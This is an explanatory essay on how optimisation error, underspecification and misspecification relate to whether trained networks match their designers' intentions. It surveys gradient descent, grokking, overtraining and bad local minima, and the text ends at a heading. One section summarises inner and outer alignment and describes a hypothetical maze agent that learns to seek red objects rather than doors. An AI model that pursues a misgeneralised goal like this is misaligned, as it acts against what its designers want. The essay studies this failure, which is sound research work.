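# Whether slow convergence and local minima predict how far trained models match their intended objectives

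## What does the training loss measure, and what does it leave out?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Training is the search for parameters that make the function do something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. This is usually done by lowering a loss, a number that measures how much the network's outputs differ from the answers in a set of examples. The training loss is the loss on the examples from which the network learns.

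Designers almost always want more than a low loss on the training examples. They want the network to behave in a certain way, including on inputs that nobody collected in advance, and this behavior is the intended objective. Training can fall short of it for ordinary reasons. The loss may fall so slowly that training ends before finding a better solution that it could have reached (slow convergence), or training may settle at parameters that no small change would improve, even though much better ones exist (a bad local minimum). Whether either failure helps predict how far the finished model departs from the intended objective depends on what the loss measures.

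### How training lowers the loss

Suppose we want a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into classes, to sort photographs of objects by shape into cubes and spheres. Somebody labels ten thousand photographs. For each one, the network outputs two probabilities, say 0.9 for cube and 0.1 for sphere, and the loss compares them with the label. The standard loss for a single photograph is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, and a confident mistake that leaves only 0.01 for the correct class gives 4.6. The training loss is the average over all the photographs.

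Hanada (2026) derives the minimum value of cross-entropy in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of introductory lecture notes. If every label is certain, the minimum is zero, which a network reaches by always giving the correct class probability 1. If the labels are random, a network minimizes its expected loss by outputting the true probabilities, but that minimum is above zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss, J, by adjusting the model's parameters in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each step moves every parameter against its slope, from θ to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where the learning rate ε sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss changes by −ε times the squared length of the gradient, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. Hanada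 compares the procedure to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it, until the ground is almost level. Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes the slopes on a small random batch of examples at each step. This takes less computation but makes the slopes noisier.

A network could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so designers also compute the loss on test data held back from training. They use a third set, the validation data, to choose between versions of the network, because choosing by test loss would bias the test result. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data. A good test result therefore shows that the network works on new photographs of the same kind, but it is weak evidence about how the network would perform on other kinds.

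Language models are typically trained in at least two stages. Pre-training starts from random parameters and fits the network to an enormous body of text, with cross-entropy on the next word or word fragment as the loss. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as instructions paired with good answers. Gradient descent works the same way in both stages, but the data changes and sometimes the loss does too.

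### Where the descent can stop

A stationary point is any setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent can stop at any of several kinds. A stationary point is a local minimum if no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, and a global minimum if no change of any size does. A network may have many global minima, and each is also a local minimum, so ending training in a local minimum is a problem only if the loss there is well above the lowest attainable. At a saddle point, the gradient is also zero, but the loss still falls in some directions. For example, the surface x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along x and falls along y.

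Simple models avoid the problem. Fitting a straight line by least squares, for example, gives a loss with a single minimum, provided there are enough points to determine the line. Deep networks have no such general guarantee, and Hanada warns students that the local minimum gradient descent finds "may or may not be the global minimum". It takes proofs and experiments to find out how often large networks end up in bad local minima.

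The shape of the loss affects how quickly training converges. For a smooth bowl-shaped loss, Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* gives the standard estimate that gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like κ·log(1/ρ) to come within a distance ρ of the lowest loss, where κ is the ratio of the bowl's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. A long narrow valley, with κ in the thousands, can take thousands of times as many steps as a round bowl, even though it has no bad local minimum. Deep networks also have plateaus, stretches in which the loss hardly changes before it falls again. On a chart of the loss, a plateau, a bad local minimum and successful convergence can all look like the same flat line.

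### Three ways to miss the intention

Optimisation error is the shortfall caused by slow convergence and bad local minima. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define it as the training loss of the finished network minus the lowest training loss that any network of the same class could have. Bottou and Bousquet, who added a term of this name to the older theory of learning errors, measured the difference on fresh data instead. They argued that there is little point in minimising the training loss very precisely, because a finite set of examples only approximates the conditions the model is meant for. Some training runs are deliberately stopped before convergence, and with a fixed budget of computing time, rougher optimisation on more examples can give a better model. In their analysis, which covers linear models with bowl-shaped losses, stochastic methods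 were the worst at optimisation but the best at generalising.

Theoretical analyses have often left out optimisation error. Jiao and colleagues review three approaches to the accuracy of deep networks, and two of them assume that this error is zero. Their general bound adds three terms: the optimisation error, an approximation error (because even the best network in the class may fit poorly) and twice a statistical error (because the training examples are only a sample). The sum limits how far the network's expected loss can exceed the lowest that any predictor could achieve. Every term compares one loss with another, so the bound does not take the designers' intention into account. Even if all three terms were zero, the network would only be the best possible predictor of labels produced in the same way as the training labels.

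The training loss can fail to capture the intended objective in two ways. One is underspecification, in which several models fit the training objective equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system with more unknowns than equations, where the equations don't determine a single solution. The paper's stricter definition also requires the models to perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model training produces then depends partly on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it more likely to reach one solution than others that fit equally well. It can also depend on chance, including the random seed that sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

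Misspecification is a difference between what the training objective rewards and what the designers intended. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' examination that the picture of the skin might lack, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it. That ink would be missing in a hospital that wanted the network to make the diagnosis itself. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural and describe a way to distinguish them from underspecification. If the objective forces the defect, two identically trained models should both show it, whereas models from an underspecified procedure will differ on unfamiliar data.

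### Cubes, spheres and colours

The shape classifier can suffer from all three, and its numbers are easy to work out. Let the photographs contain equal numbers of cubes and spheres, let every label follow the shape, and let colour agree with shape in 98% of cases: 98% of the cubes are red and 98% of the spheres blue, with the colours swapped in the rest. A network that sorts by shape can reach a loss of zero. A network that uses colour alone can at best output a probability of 0.98 for "cube" whenever the object is red, and likewise for "sphere" when it is blue. Its loss is

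−(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.098 nats.

Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 nats, so colour alone removes about 86% of the loss. If colour agrees with shape in 99.9% of the photographs, the same formula gives about 0.008. At 100% it gives zero, and the two rules have the same loss.

In a warehouse where colour and shape are unrelated, the shape rule is still always right, but the colour rule is wrong half the time, whichever training set it came from.

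| Agreement of colour and shape in training | Training loss of the shape rule | Training loss of the best colour rule | Errors of the colour rule where colour and shape are independent | Loss of the same colour rule there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 0.098 | 50% | 1.97 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.008 | 50% | 3.45 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% | no upper limit |

The values in the last column rise as the training loss falls. A colour rule learned from a tidier training set makes more confident predictions, so each mistake in the warehouse incurs a higher loss.

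At 98%, a network that has stopped at the colour rule has an optimisation error of 0.098 nats, provided that it could represent the shape rule. This excess loss is visible, and the network could reduce it by taking account of shape, as the designers want. Hanada gives a hypothetical example of a similar local minimum, in which a few photographs of huskies in snow might lead a network to treat snow as a sign of a dog. Random batches help training to escape, because the minimum disappears whenever those photographs are absent from the batch. The example shows why people connect getting stuck with learning the wrong thing. But the escape depends on other photographs that contradict the snow rule. If every dog in the collection had stood in snow, and nothing else did, the snow rule would have been a global minimum.

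Even in the favourable case, the network could reach zero training loss by keeping the colour rule and memorising the 200 exceptions among its 10,000 photographs. Its error rate in the warehouse would then stay close to 50%. Fresh photographs from the original source would reveal the problem, but only as an error rate of about 2%.

A loss of 0.098 is also hard to recognise as too high. Suppose that in a second data set colour is irrelevant, but the people who label the photographs get 2% of them wrong at random. A network that has mastered shape, and is too small to memorise individual mistakes, can do no better on these labels than to be 98% confident, so its loss is again 0.098 nats. A loss curve that levels off at 0.098 could therefore come from a network that has ignored shape or from one that has learned it as well as the labels permit. To tell them apart, an observer must know the best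 attainable loss. One can calculate it for a toy problem, but nobody can for a language model, because some of the text is unpredictable even for an ideal predictor and no one knows exactly how much. Jiao and colleagues describe a mathematical way around this difficulty, in which they compare the trained network with a reference network built by hand, whose error a theorem bounds. So far, the full guarantees they present hold for a special architecture of parallel subnetworks and a special form of gradient descent.

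At 99.9% agreement, the optimisation error comes entirely from ten photographs in 10,000, and a designer who stops training when the loss is within 0.01 of its floor will never notice it. At 100% there is no optimisation error, and the problem is purely one of underspecification. A network that sorts by colour has a perfect training loss, and a perfect test loss on photographs from the same source, so neither longer training nor a better optimiser would help.

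Changing only the labels turns the 98% case into an example of misspecification. If the people labelling the photographs are in a hurry and go by colour, they give the 200 exceptions the wrong shape label. The colour rule then has a loss of zero, while the shape rule can't get below 0.098. A network that stops short of the lowest loss may now be closer to the intended objective than one that reaches it.

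### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, divided the AI safety problem of making a model do what its designers want into two parts. Outer alignment is the task of closing the gap between the loss function and the designers' goal. Inner alignment applies when the model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some criterion represented inside it. The task is then to close the gap between that criterion and the loss. Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and the two can be told apart only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

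The maze corresponds to the 100% row of the table, with a reward instead of a loss. But the classifier is not a failure of inner alignment on this definition, because a network that only maps colours to labels performs no search and has no internal criterion that could be misaligned. This narrow sense is still in use, but many researchers apply the term to any model that stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there. This broader kind of failure is also called goal misgeneralisation. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger kept "inner alignment" for the narrow sense and proposed "objective robustness" for the broad one.

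Misspecification corresponds fairly well to a failure of outer alignment. The follow-up post defines a loss function as outer aligned if every model that is optimal on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has acceptable aims. This definition assumes away optimisation error and underspecification, leaving only the content of the loss function. Readers objected that a model could be optimal on any finite dataset by memorising the answers, which would make the test impossible to pass. Hubinger replied that, to count as optimal, a model must give the best answer on every input it ever receives, including after deployment. Other researchers use a weaker condition, under which an objective is outer aligned if it produces the desired behaviour on the training data, and they treat behaviour on all other data as a matter of inner alignment.

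Inner alignment failures, in the broad sense, fit most naturally under underspecification, but some fall outside it. At 98% agreement, for example, the colour rule is already the wrong rule, and the error shows up in the training loss. Optimisation error has no clear place in the scheme. Hubinger and colleagues note only in passing that early in training a model's internal criterion may differ from the loss by any amount, even on familiar inputs, and that enough training should eventually produce high scores on those inputs.

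Slow convergence and local minima belong to one of the three sources, and how they bear on the other two is not obvious in advance. A stall in training would be a useful warning about the shape classifier at 98% agreement. At 100% agreement, the absence of a stall would not be reassuring, and with the hurried labels a stall might even be a good sign. Suppose a forecaster already knows the task, the network, the data and the final loss. The question is whether also knowing that training converged slowly, or got stuck, would help them estimate how far the model's behaviour will depart from what its designers intended, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

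## How can slow convergence hide what a model has not learned?

A network can remove almost all of its training loss while learning almost nothing about one of the things its designers wanted it to learn. The smallest model that shows this multiplies two parameters, a and b, whose product should equal a target σ, and its loss is ½(σ − ab)². Here σ represents the strength of a feature, meaning a regularity in the data that the network should learn, and ab represents how much of it the network has learned so far. The multiplication represents depth, because each layer of a network multiplies the signal by its own weights.

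### A strong feature and a weak one

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two parameters move at these speeds:

da/dt = b(σ − ab), db/dt = a(σ − ab).

Each speed has the other parameter as a factor, so when both are near zero neither moves much, however large the error. If a and b start out equal, their product s = ab obeys

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

At first s is tiny, the bracket is close to σ, and s grows exponentially at the rate 2σ. As s approaches its target, the bracket shrinks and the growth dies away. This gives an S-shaped curve, which climbs from a starting value s₀ to half its target at time

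t = (1/2σ) ln(σ/s₀ − 1).

The flat start of the S is a plateau caused by a saddle point at a = b = 0. From there, the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The surface has no bad local minima; training is just slow to leave the area around the saddle.

Suppose the model must learn two features, with strengths 1 and 0.1. Each feature has its own pair of parameters and starts from s₀ = 0.0001. The strong feature is half learned after about 4.6 time units, and the weak one after about 34.5.

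| Time | Strong feature learned | Weak feature learned | Share of the initial loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 99.1% |
| 34.5 | 100% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | over 99.99% |

At time 10, the model's loss has fallen by about 99%, but the model has learned less than 1% of the weak feature. The loss is still falling, but about 20,000 times more slowly than at its steepest point, and doubling the training time would remove only another 0.1% of the initial loss. Most people looking at that curve would say the run had converged.

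Rarity can slow learning even more than weakness does. If the second feature has full strength but matters in only one example out of a hundred, its contributions to the average loss and to the gradient shrink by a factor of 100. This rare feature adds as much to the initial loss as the weak one did, but it takes about 460 time units to get halfway, more than thirteen times as long. At time 10 the total loss is about 0.005 in both cases, so the loss does not show how much longer the missing feature will take to learn.

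A lot of intended behaviour has a similarly weak effect on training. A company may care a great deal that its assistant recognises a medical emergency, but if such conversations make up one in ten thousand training examples, they contribute very little to the average loss. The classifier of cubes and spheres can have the same problem when colour matches shape in 98% of examples. If colour is easier to pick up from the pixels, the network learns it first, and the 200 exceptions then pull it only weakly towards shape.

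However, the equations apply equally to wanted and unwanted features. If the weak feature is a bias in the labels, stopping at time 10 keeps it out of the model. For the same reason, maximising a flawed reward slowly can leave a model closer to what people want. The example shows that unfinished training tends to leave out features that are weak or rare in the data, which is a loss only if the designers wanted the model to learn them.

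### From two parameters to whole networks

The two-parameter equations come from a theory of deep linear networks, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) set out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer could. Training is still complicated because the loss is not bowl-shaped in the weights. Saxe and his co-authors split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength. For suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, each pattern then follows the two-parameter equations separately. The time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. The loss surface has saddle points, but every local minimum is also a global one.

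Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on a network that had to learn 1,000 properties for each of 32 items. A branching process generated the properties, so items on nearby branches resembled one another. Starting from small random weights, the simulated linear network followed the predicted S-curves reasonably well. A network with non-linear units did too, although they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

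In tree-like data the strongest patterns are the broad divisions, so a network trained on living things should separate plants from animals well before it separates one bird from another. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) used deep linear networks to explain how children acquire concepts, which also tend to become finer with age. Because the network learns exceptions and fine distinctions last, those are what it will be missing if training stops early.

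This theory describes deep linear networks, which nobody would deploy. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that they can represent only linear mappings and that researchers use them as a tractable model of how depth affects learning. Results from these networks can't establish how long a large language model will take to learn a particular feature, or even that strength alone decides the order in which the model learns features. They do prove that a long plateau can occur without a local minimum.

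### Progress behind a flat loss

In the two-feature example, a low loss hides something the model has not learned. A model can also make substantial progress while its loss stays high and flat.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a problem called sparse parity. The input might be a random string of 50 bits, with a label that depends on whether an even or an odd number of three particular bits are 1. A network that has identified only two of those three bits still does no better than guessing. They tested fifteen network designs on strings of up to 30 bits with up to four relevant ones. With a suitable learning rate, every design reached perfect accuracy on every version of the problem in at least a fifth of 25 random trials. In almost all the designs, the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

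Barak and colleagues propose that the gradient, averaged over many examples, is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this difference. If training instead found the answer by random search, some runs would succeed early, but none did in a million trials. Repeated runs from the same initial weights also finished at similar times, even when trained on different examples. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues prove that as the strings get longer, the share of training time before convergence that is spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100%.

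Progress was visible in the weights during the plateau. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily, and it grew differently when the same network was trained on meaningless labels. An observer who saw only the error could not have told the network that was about to solve the puzzle from the one that never would.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network's training loss falls early, but its accuracy on data it has not seen improves only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who introduced the term in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested them on the other half. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that the task was arithmetic. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. On the other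 half, there was very little sign of learning before 100,000 steps, and accuracy approached 100% only after nearly a million.

The delay depended strongly on how much data the network got. In a related task, composing permutations of five objects, the network trained on 25–30% of the data, and removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose roughly together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted training, even when it saw 95% of the table. Power and colleagues concluded that it had only memorised those answers. Its training accuracy reached 100%, as the division network's did, so that figure could not be used to predict that only the division network would later find the rule.

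Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and worked out how it computes the sums. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a pattern called grokking. The trained network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations to get the sum, using five particular frequencies. Deleting those five from its calculations reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

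Knowing the algorithm, they could go back through the run and measure how much of it existed at each point. They found three overlapping stages. The network memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation mechanism while test accuracy was still poor, and finally lost the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped in that last stage, after the mechanism was in place. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and apply them to earlier points afterwards. This makes the measures hard to use as an early warning, because someone who doesn't yet know what the network will learn wouldn't know to look for the five frequencies.

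Accuracy on the training examples had converged during the long wait, but Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Part of what training was optimising could therefore still improve after the network had fitted its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an influential explanation along these lines by Varma and colleagues. Memorising and generalising mechanisms compete inside the network, and weight decay eventually favours the one that produces the same answers with smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted that a network that had grokked could also lose its ability to generalise.

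Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation (weight decay is one form of it), but Power and colleagues produced their million-step example without weight decay. Grokking also isn't limited to transformers doing arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, could induce it on images, language and molecules, and eliminate it on the algorithmic tasks where it was expected. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss change with the overall size of the weights. Beyond a certain size, the training loss stays low while the test loss climbs. A delay of a million steps is therefore partly an artefact of the set-up, but a model can still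 begin to perform well on new inputs long after its measured performance on the training data has stopped improving.

### Detours in slow runs

In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether training runs that converge slowly pass through different states from faster runs with the same set-up. They repeated the modular-addition experiment with 40 random seeds and summarised each network's weights at each point in training with 14 statistics, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that divides a sequence into a small number of recurring states, and traced each run's path through those states.

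All 40 runs began in the same state and ended in the same low-loss state, but they left the first by three different exits.

| Route out of the initial state | Runs | Mean epochs to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the final state | 2 | 1,810 |
| Through one intermediate state | 34 | 2,950 |
| Through a different state first | 4 | 5,450 |

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. Fast runs left the initial state with a moderate drop in the size of their weights, while in slow runs the drop was too small or too large. The share of time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in convergence time. However, that figure describes completed runs, and they say they did not try to predict convergence from the early part of a run.

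Detours depended more on the training recipe than on the task. All runs of an ordinary image classifier followed a single path. When the researchers removed two standard stabilising components, the path forked, and the slower branch took about 7,300 steps on average, compared with 3,500 for the faster one. Adding a stabilising component to the modular-addition network and using smaller batches made it converge about 30 times faster and removed the forks.

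This study measured how long validation accuracy took to pass a threshold, so it doesn't show whether networks that took a detour behaved any differently once they reached it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the same method could relate a run's path to something like gender bias, which would be much closer to the question here, but they did not run that test. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and their co-authors, offers a little evidence. They trained networks on three simple tasks, including modular addition, by both a slow route (grokking) and a steady one. On these tasks, both routes led to the same features, but how efficiently the networks encoded them differed by up to a factor of ten.

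Convergence speed matters much more if training stops after a fixed number of epochs. If a designer had halted all 40 addition runs at 2,500 epochs, then going by the averages, the two direct runs would already have generalised and most of the others would not have, though all 40 would have fitted the training data almost perfectly.

### Language models stop early

Developers train language models on a fixed budget and usually end pre-training while the loss is still falling, because computing time costs money and a larger model or a later training stage may be a better use of it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pre-training on web-scale text rarely converges in practice. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of a given computing budget was about 20 tokens of text (words or fragments of words)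 per parameter. Developers soon went far past this to get more out of small models. Llama-2-7B was trained on 13 times the recommended amount and Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion tokens, on more than 90 times.

A language model's loss averages over very many features, so progress on one of them can stall for most of training without visibly affecting the total. Visible changes in the loss are also hard to interpret. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that the loss may rise because a batch contains gibberish, or because the model is developing in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a local form of grokking in language models, in which generalisation kept changing after the training loss had levelled off, while the network's internal pathways became simpler and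 more consistent. If this holds widely, a level training loss is poor evidence that a model has finished learning from the text it has seen.

Longer pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning, so it isn't always the cautious choice. Springer and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters whose developers had published intermediate versions. They fine-tuned versions from different points in pre-training to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pre-training always performed better. Afterwards, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on general benchmarks, level with a version trained on half as much text. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drops were small. They found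 no such effect in the same tests of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

They attribute the damage to the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to the trained weights of a separate set of small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt it, and beyond some point the extra harm exceeded the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower learning rate can avoid or postpone the problem, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

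Their mathematical explanation starts from the same linear networks as the two-parameter example. Pre-training adds features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature of strength σ lowers the loss by about σ², but later changes can disrupt it. If those changes are random noise with variance γ², in a network with d inputs and d outputs, the disruption adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss. The feature therefore helps overall only if σ is greater than 2dγ², so the weak features, which arrive last, are the first to do more harm than good. Stopping before they arrive also has a drawback. In the idealised version of this theory, a feature that is still at zero when pre-training ends is exactly on its saddle point, so it stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, even if the new examples clearly require it.

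Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, put less of the blame on the length of training and more on the common practice of lowering the learning rate late in pre-training. Smaller steps let the model settle into sharper regions of the loss surface, where a small change in the parameters alters its predictions more. Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and then lowered it. Fine-tuning began to erase much more of the model's general ability at exactly the point where the rate began to fall. A higher learning rate in fine-tuning also increased forgetting, even among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss.

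Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models have between one and three billion parameters. Training length may also matter, because Springer and colleagues found that longer training increased sensitivity even among small models that all had their learning rate lowered to zero. But longer schedules also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of training length and low rates are still hard to separate. In both studies, the pre-training loss improves throughout training, so it does not reveal the damage.

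### What to conclude from a slow run

If the loss is still falling, even slowly, the model has not finished fitting its training data. But the falling loss doesn't show what the model has yet to learn. It could be a safety-relevant exception, a fine distinction that doesn't matter, or a quirk of the labels that the designers don't want the model to learn. A forecaster who knows the data can at least guess that the model has yet to learn the rare and faint patterns, and this is probably the most useful inference that slow convergence supports.

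The time a finished run spent on plateaus is weak evidence of how much the model learned. The slow addition networks reached the same accuracy as the fast ones, and changing a component or the batch size made the delays disappear. A quick, smooth descent isn't reassuring either. The division network fit the half of the data it was trained on within 1,000 steps, but nearly all of its useful learning came later.

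A more direct check is to measure the behaviour separately. At time 10 in the two-feature example, the total loss had fallen by 99%, but the part due to the weak feature had fallen by only 1.3%. A test set containing only the cases where that feature matters would have exposed the gap immediately, but somebody has to think of the feature before they can build one.

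## Do neural networks get stuck in bad local minima?

In the two-parameter example, training was slow but eventually succeeded because the flat region surrounded a saddle point. At a bad local minimum, extra time would make no difference. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, recalls a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm handles every case efficiently. He says that such concerns played a major role in shrinking the field. Once large networks began to work, theorists started from the opposite guess, which *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, states as "every local-min is global-min". The guess is true of deep linear networks and false of most others, but extra width makes bad local minima much less of a problem.

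### Linear networks have no bad local minima

Kawaguchi proved the conjecture for deep linear networks of any depth and width with squared-error loss, under mild conditions on the data. In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Laurent and von Brecht (2017) extended the result to every convex (bowl-shaped) loss without kinks, including cross-entropy. Their proof needs no conditions on the data, but it requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input or the output. They also constructed a loss with a kink for which a bad local minimum exists.

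The layers of a linear network multiply out to a single matrix, and the loss is a bowl-shaped function of that matrix. Splitting the matrix into layers creates new stationary points, such as the one where every weight is zero. The proofs show that these are saddle points unless the matrix is already the best one.

Depth can make the saddles much harder to leave. With two parameters, the loss ½(1 − ab)² curves downwards from the origin along the line a = b. With three, the loss ½(1 − abc)² has no curvature at the origin. If every parameter starts at 0.01, the product of two takes 4.6 time units to get halfway to its target, and the product of three takes about 99. Kawaguchi found such flat saddles in all linear networks with three or more layers of weights. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) therefore warns that a favourable loss surface does not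 by itself guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

Kawaguchi extended his theorem to non-linear networks by assuming that the units switch on and off at random, independently of the input. In a real network the input determines which units are on, so the assumption removes what makes the network non-linear.

### Why ordinary networks do have them

Most non-linear networks use units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A bad local minimum can occur with only two ReLUs and three data points. In one example, the inputs x are −1, 0 and 1, and the correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Two units can fit these outputs exactly if one receives x and the other receives −x.

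If both units now have positive biases large enough to keep them on for all three inputs, the network's output is a straight line in x. The best straight line through these points is flat, at a height of 2/3, and gives a loss of 1/3 (half the sum of the squared errors). No small change to the parameters switches a unit off for any of the three inputs, so the output stays a straight line and the loss can't fall. Training that reaches this point gets stuck, even though other parameter values would fit all three points perfectly.

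Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that the same construction works for almost any dataset. Their theorem covers ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer of at least two units and a single output, trained with squared error. If the inputs all differ and no linear model fits the data perfectly, as is normal in practice, there are infinitely many bad local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear model. This holds even when a unit's slope is 1 on one side and 1.001 on the other. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) extends the idea to networks of any depth and width whose units have a straight section.

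### How often does training end in one?

These proofs establish that bad minima exist somewhere on the loss surface but leave open whether training ever goes near them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested this on a task with a known perfect solution. A "teacher" network with a fixed number of ReLU units produced the answers, and a "student" network of the same form was trained to reproduce them. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each network size, then used exact arithmetic to check that the runs with a high final loss had stopped next to a local minimum.

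| Units in the teacher | Runs stuck, student the same size | Runs stuck, one extra unit | Runs stuck, two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

Training rarely got stuck in the smallest networks, but 94% of runs got stuck in the largest, which had 20 units. Adding two spare units eliminated the problem at every size tested, up to 20 student units.

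The stuck students had still learned most of the task. With 20 units, the stuck runs ended with a loss of about 0.033, which is 99% lower than the loss of about 3.4 from always guessing the average answer. In the stuck runs with six units, five student units closely matched five teacher units. The sixth pointed mostly away from the remaining teacher unit, and the other five each compensated slightly for this mismatch. The model that stopped training early in the two-feature example also had a low loss and one missing feature, but here more training would not have supplied the missing feature.

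### Very wide networks

Safran and Shamir's spare units are a small instance of overparameterisation, which means giving a network more parameters than the task requires. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that with enough of it, gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss. Their theorem assumes squared error and smooth units. It follows the list of errors e, one for each training example, which changes at each step approximately as

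e → (I − ηH)e.

I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H measures how much a step that corrects one example also changes the output for another. If the smallest eigenvalue of H, λ, is positive and the learning rate is small enough, every step multiplies the size of the error by at most 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, a thousand steps leave less than 0.005% of the original error. This bound could fail if H changed during training, but in a very wide network each weight needs to move so little that H stays almost constant.

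Even for the most favourable architecture that Du and colleagues analysed, the width their theorem requires grows as the fourth power of the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 photographs would require about 10¹⁶ units in each layer, which is more than the number of parameters in any existing network. Practical networks succeed with far fewer units, so the theorem probably doesn't capture the main reason for their success.

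The bad minima of Yun and colleagues don't go away at these widths. A very wide network with random weights simply finds a fit close to where it started, before it gets anywhere near them. (Du and colleagues' units are smooth, but they note that Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLUs.)

The proof doesn't require the labels to make sense, so the theorem also guarantees a perfect fit to the hurried workers' colour labels. It therefore rules out optimisation error but not misspecification.

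### What carries over to language models

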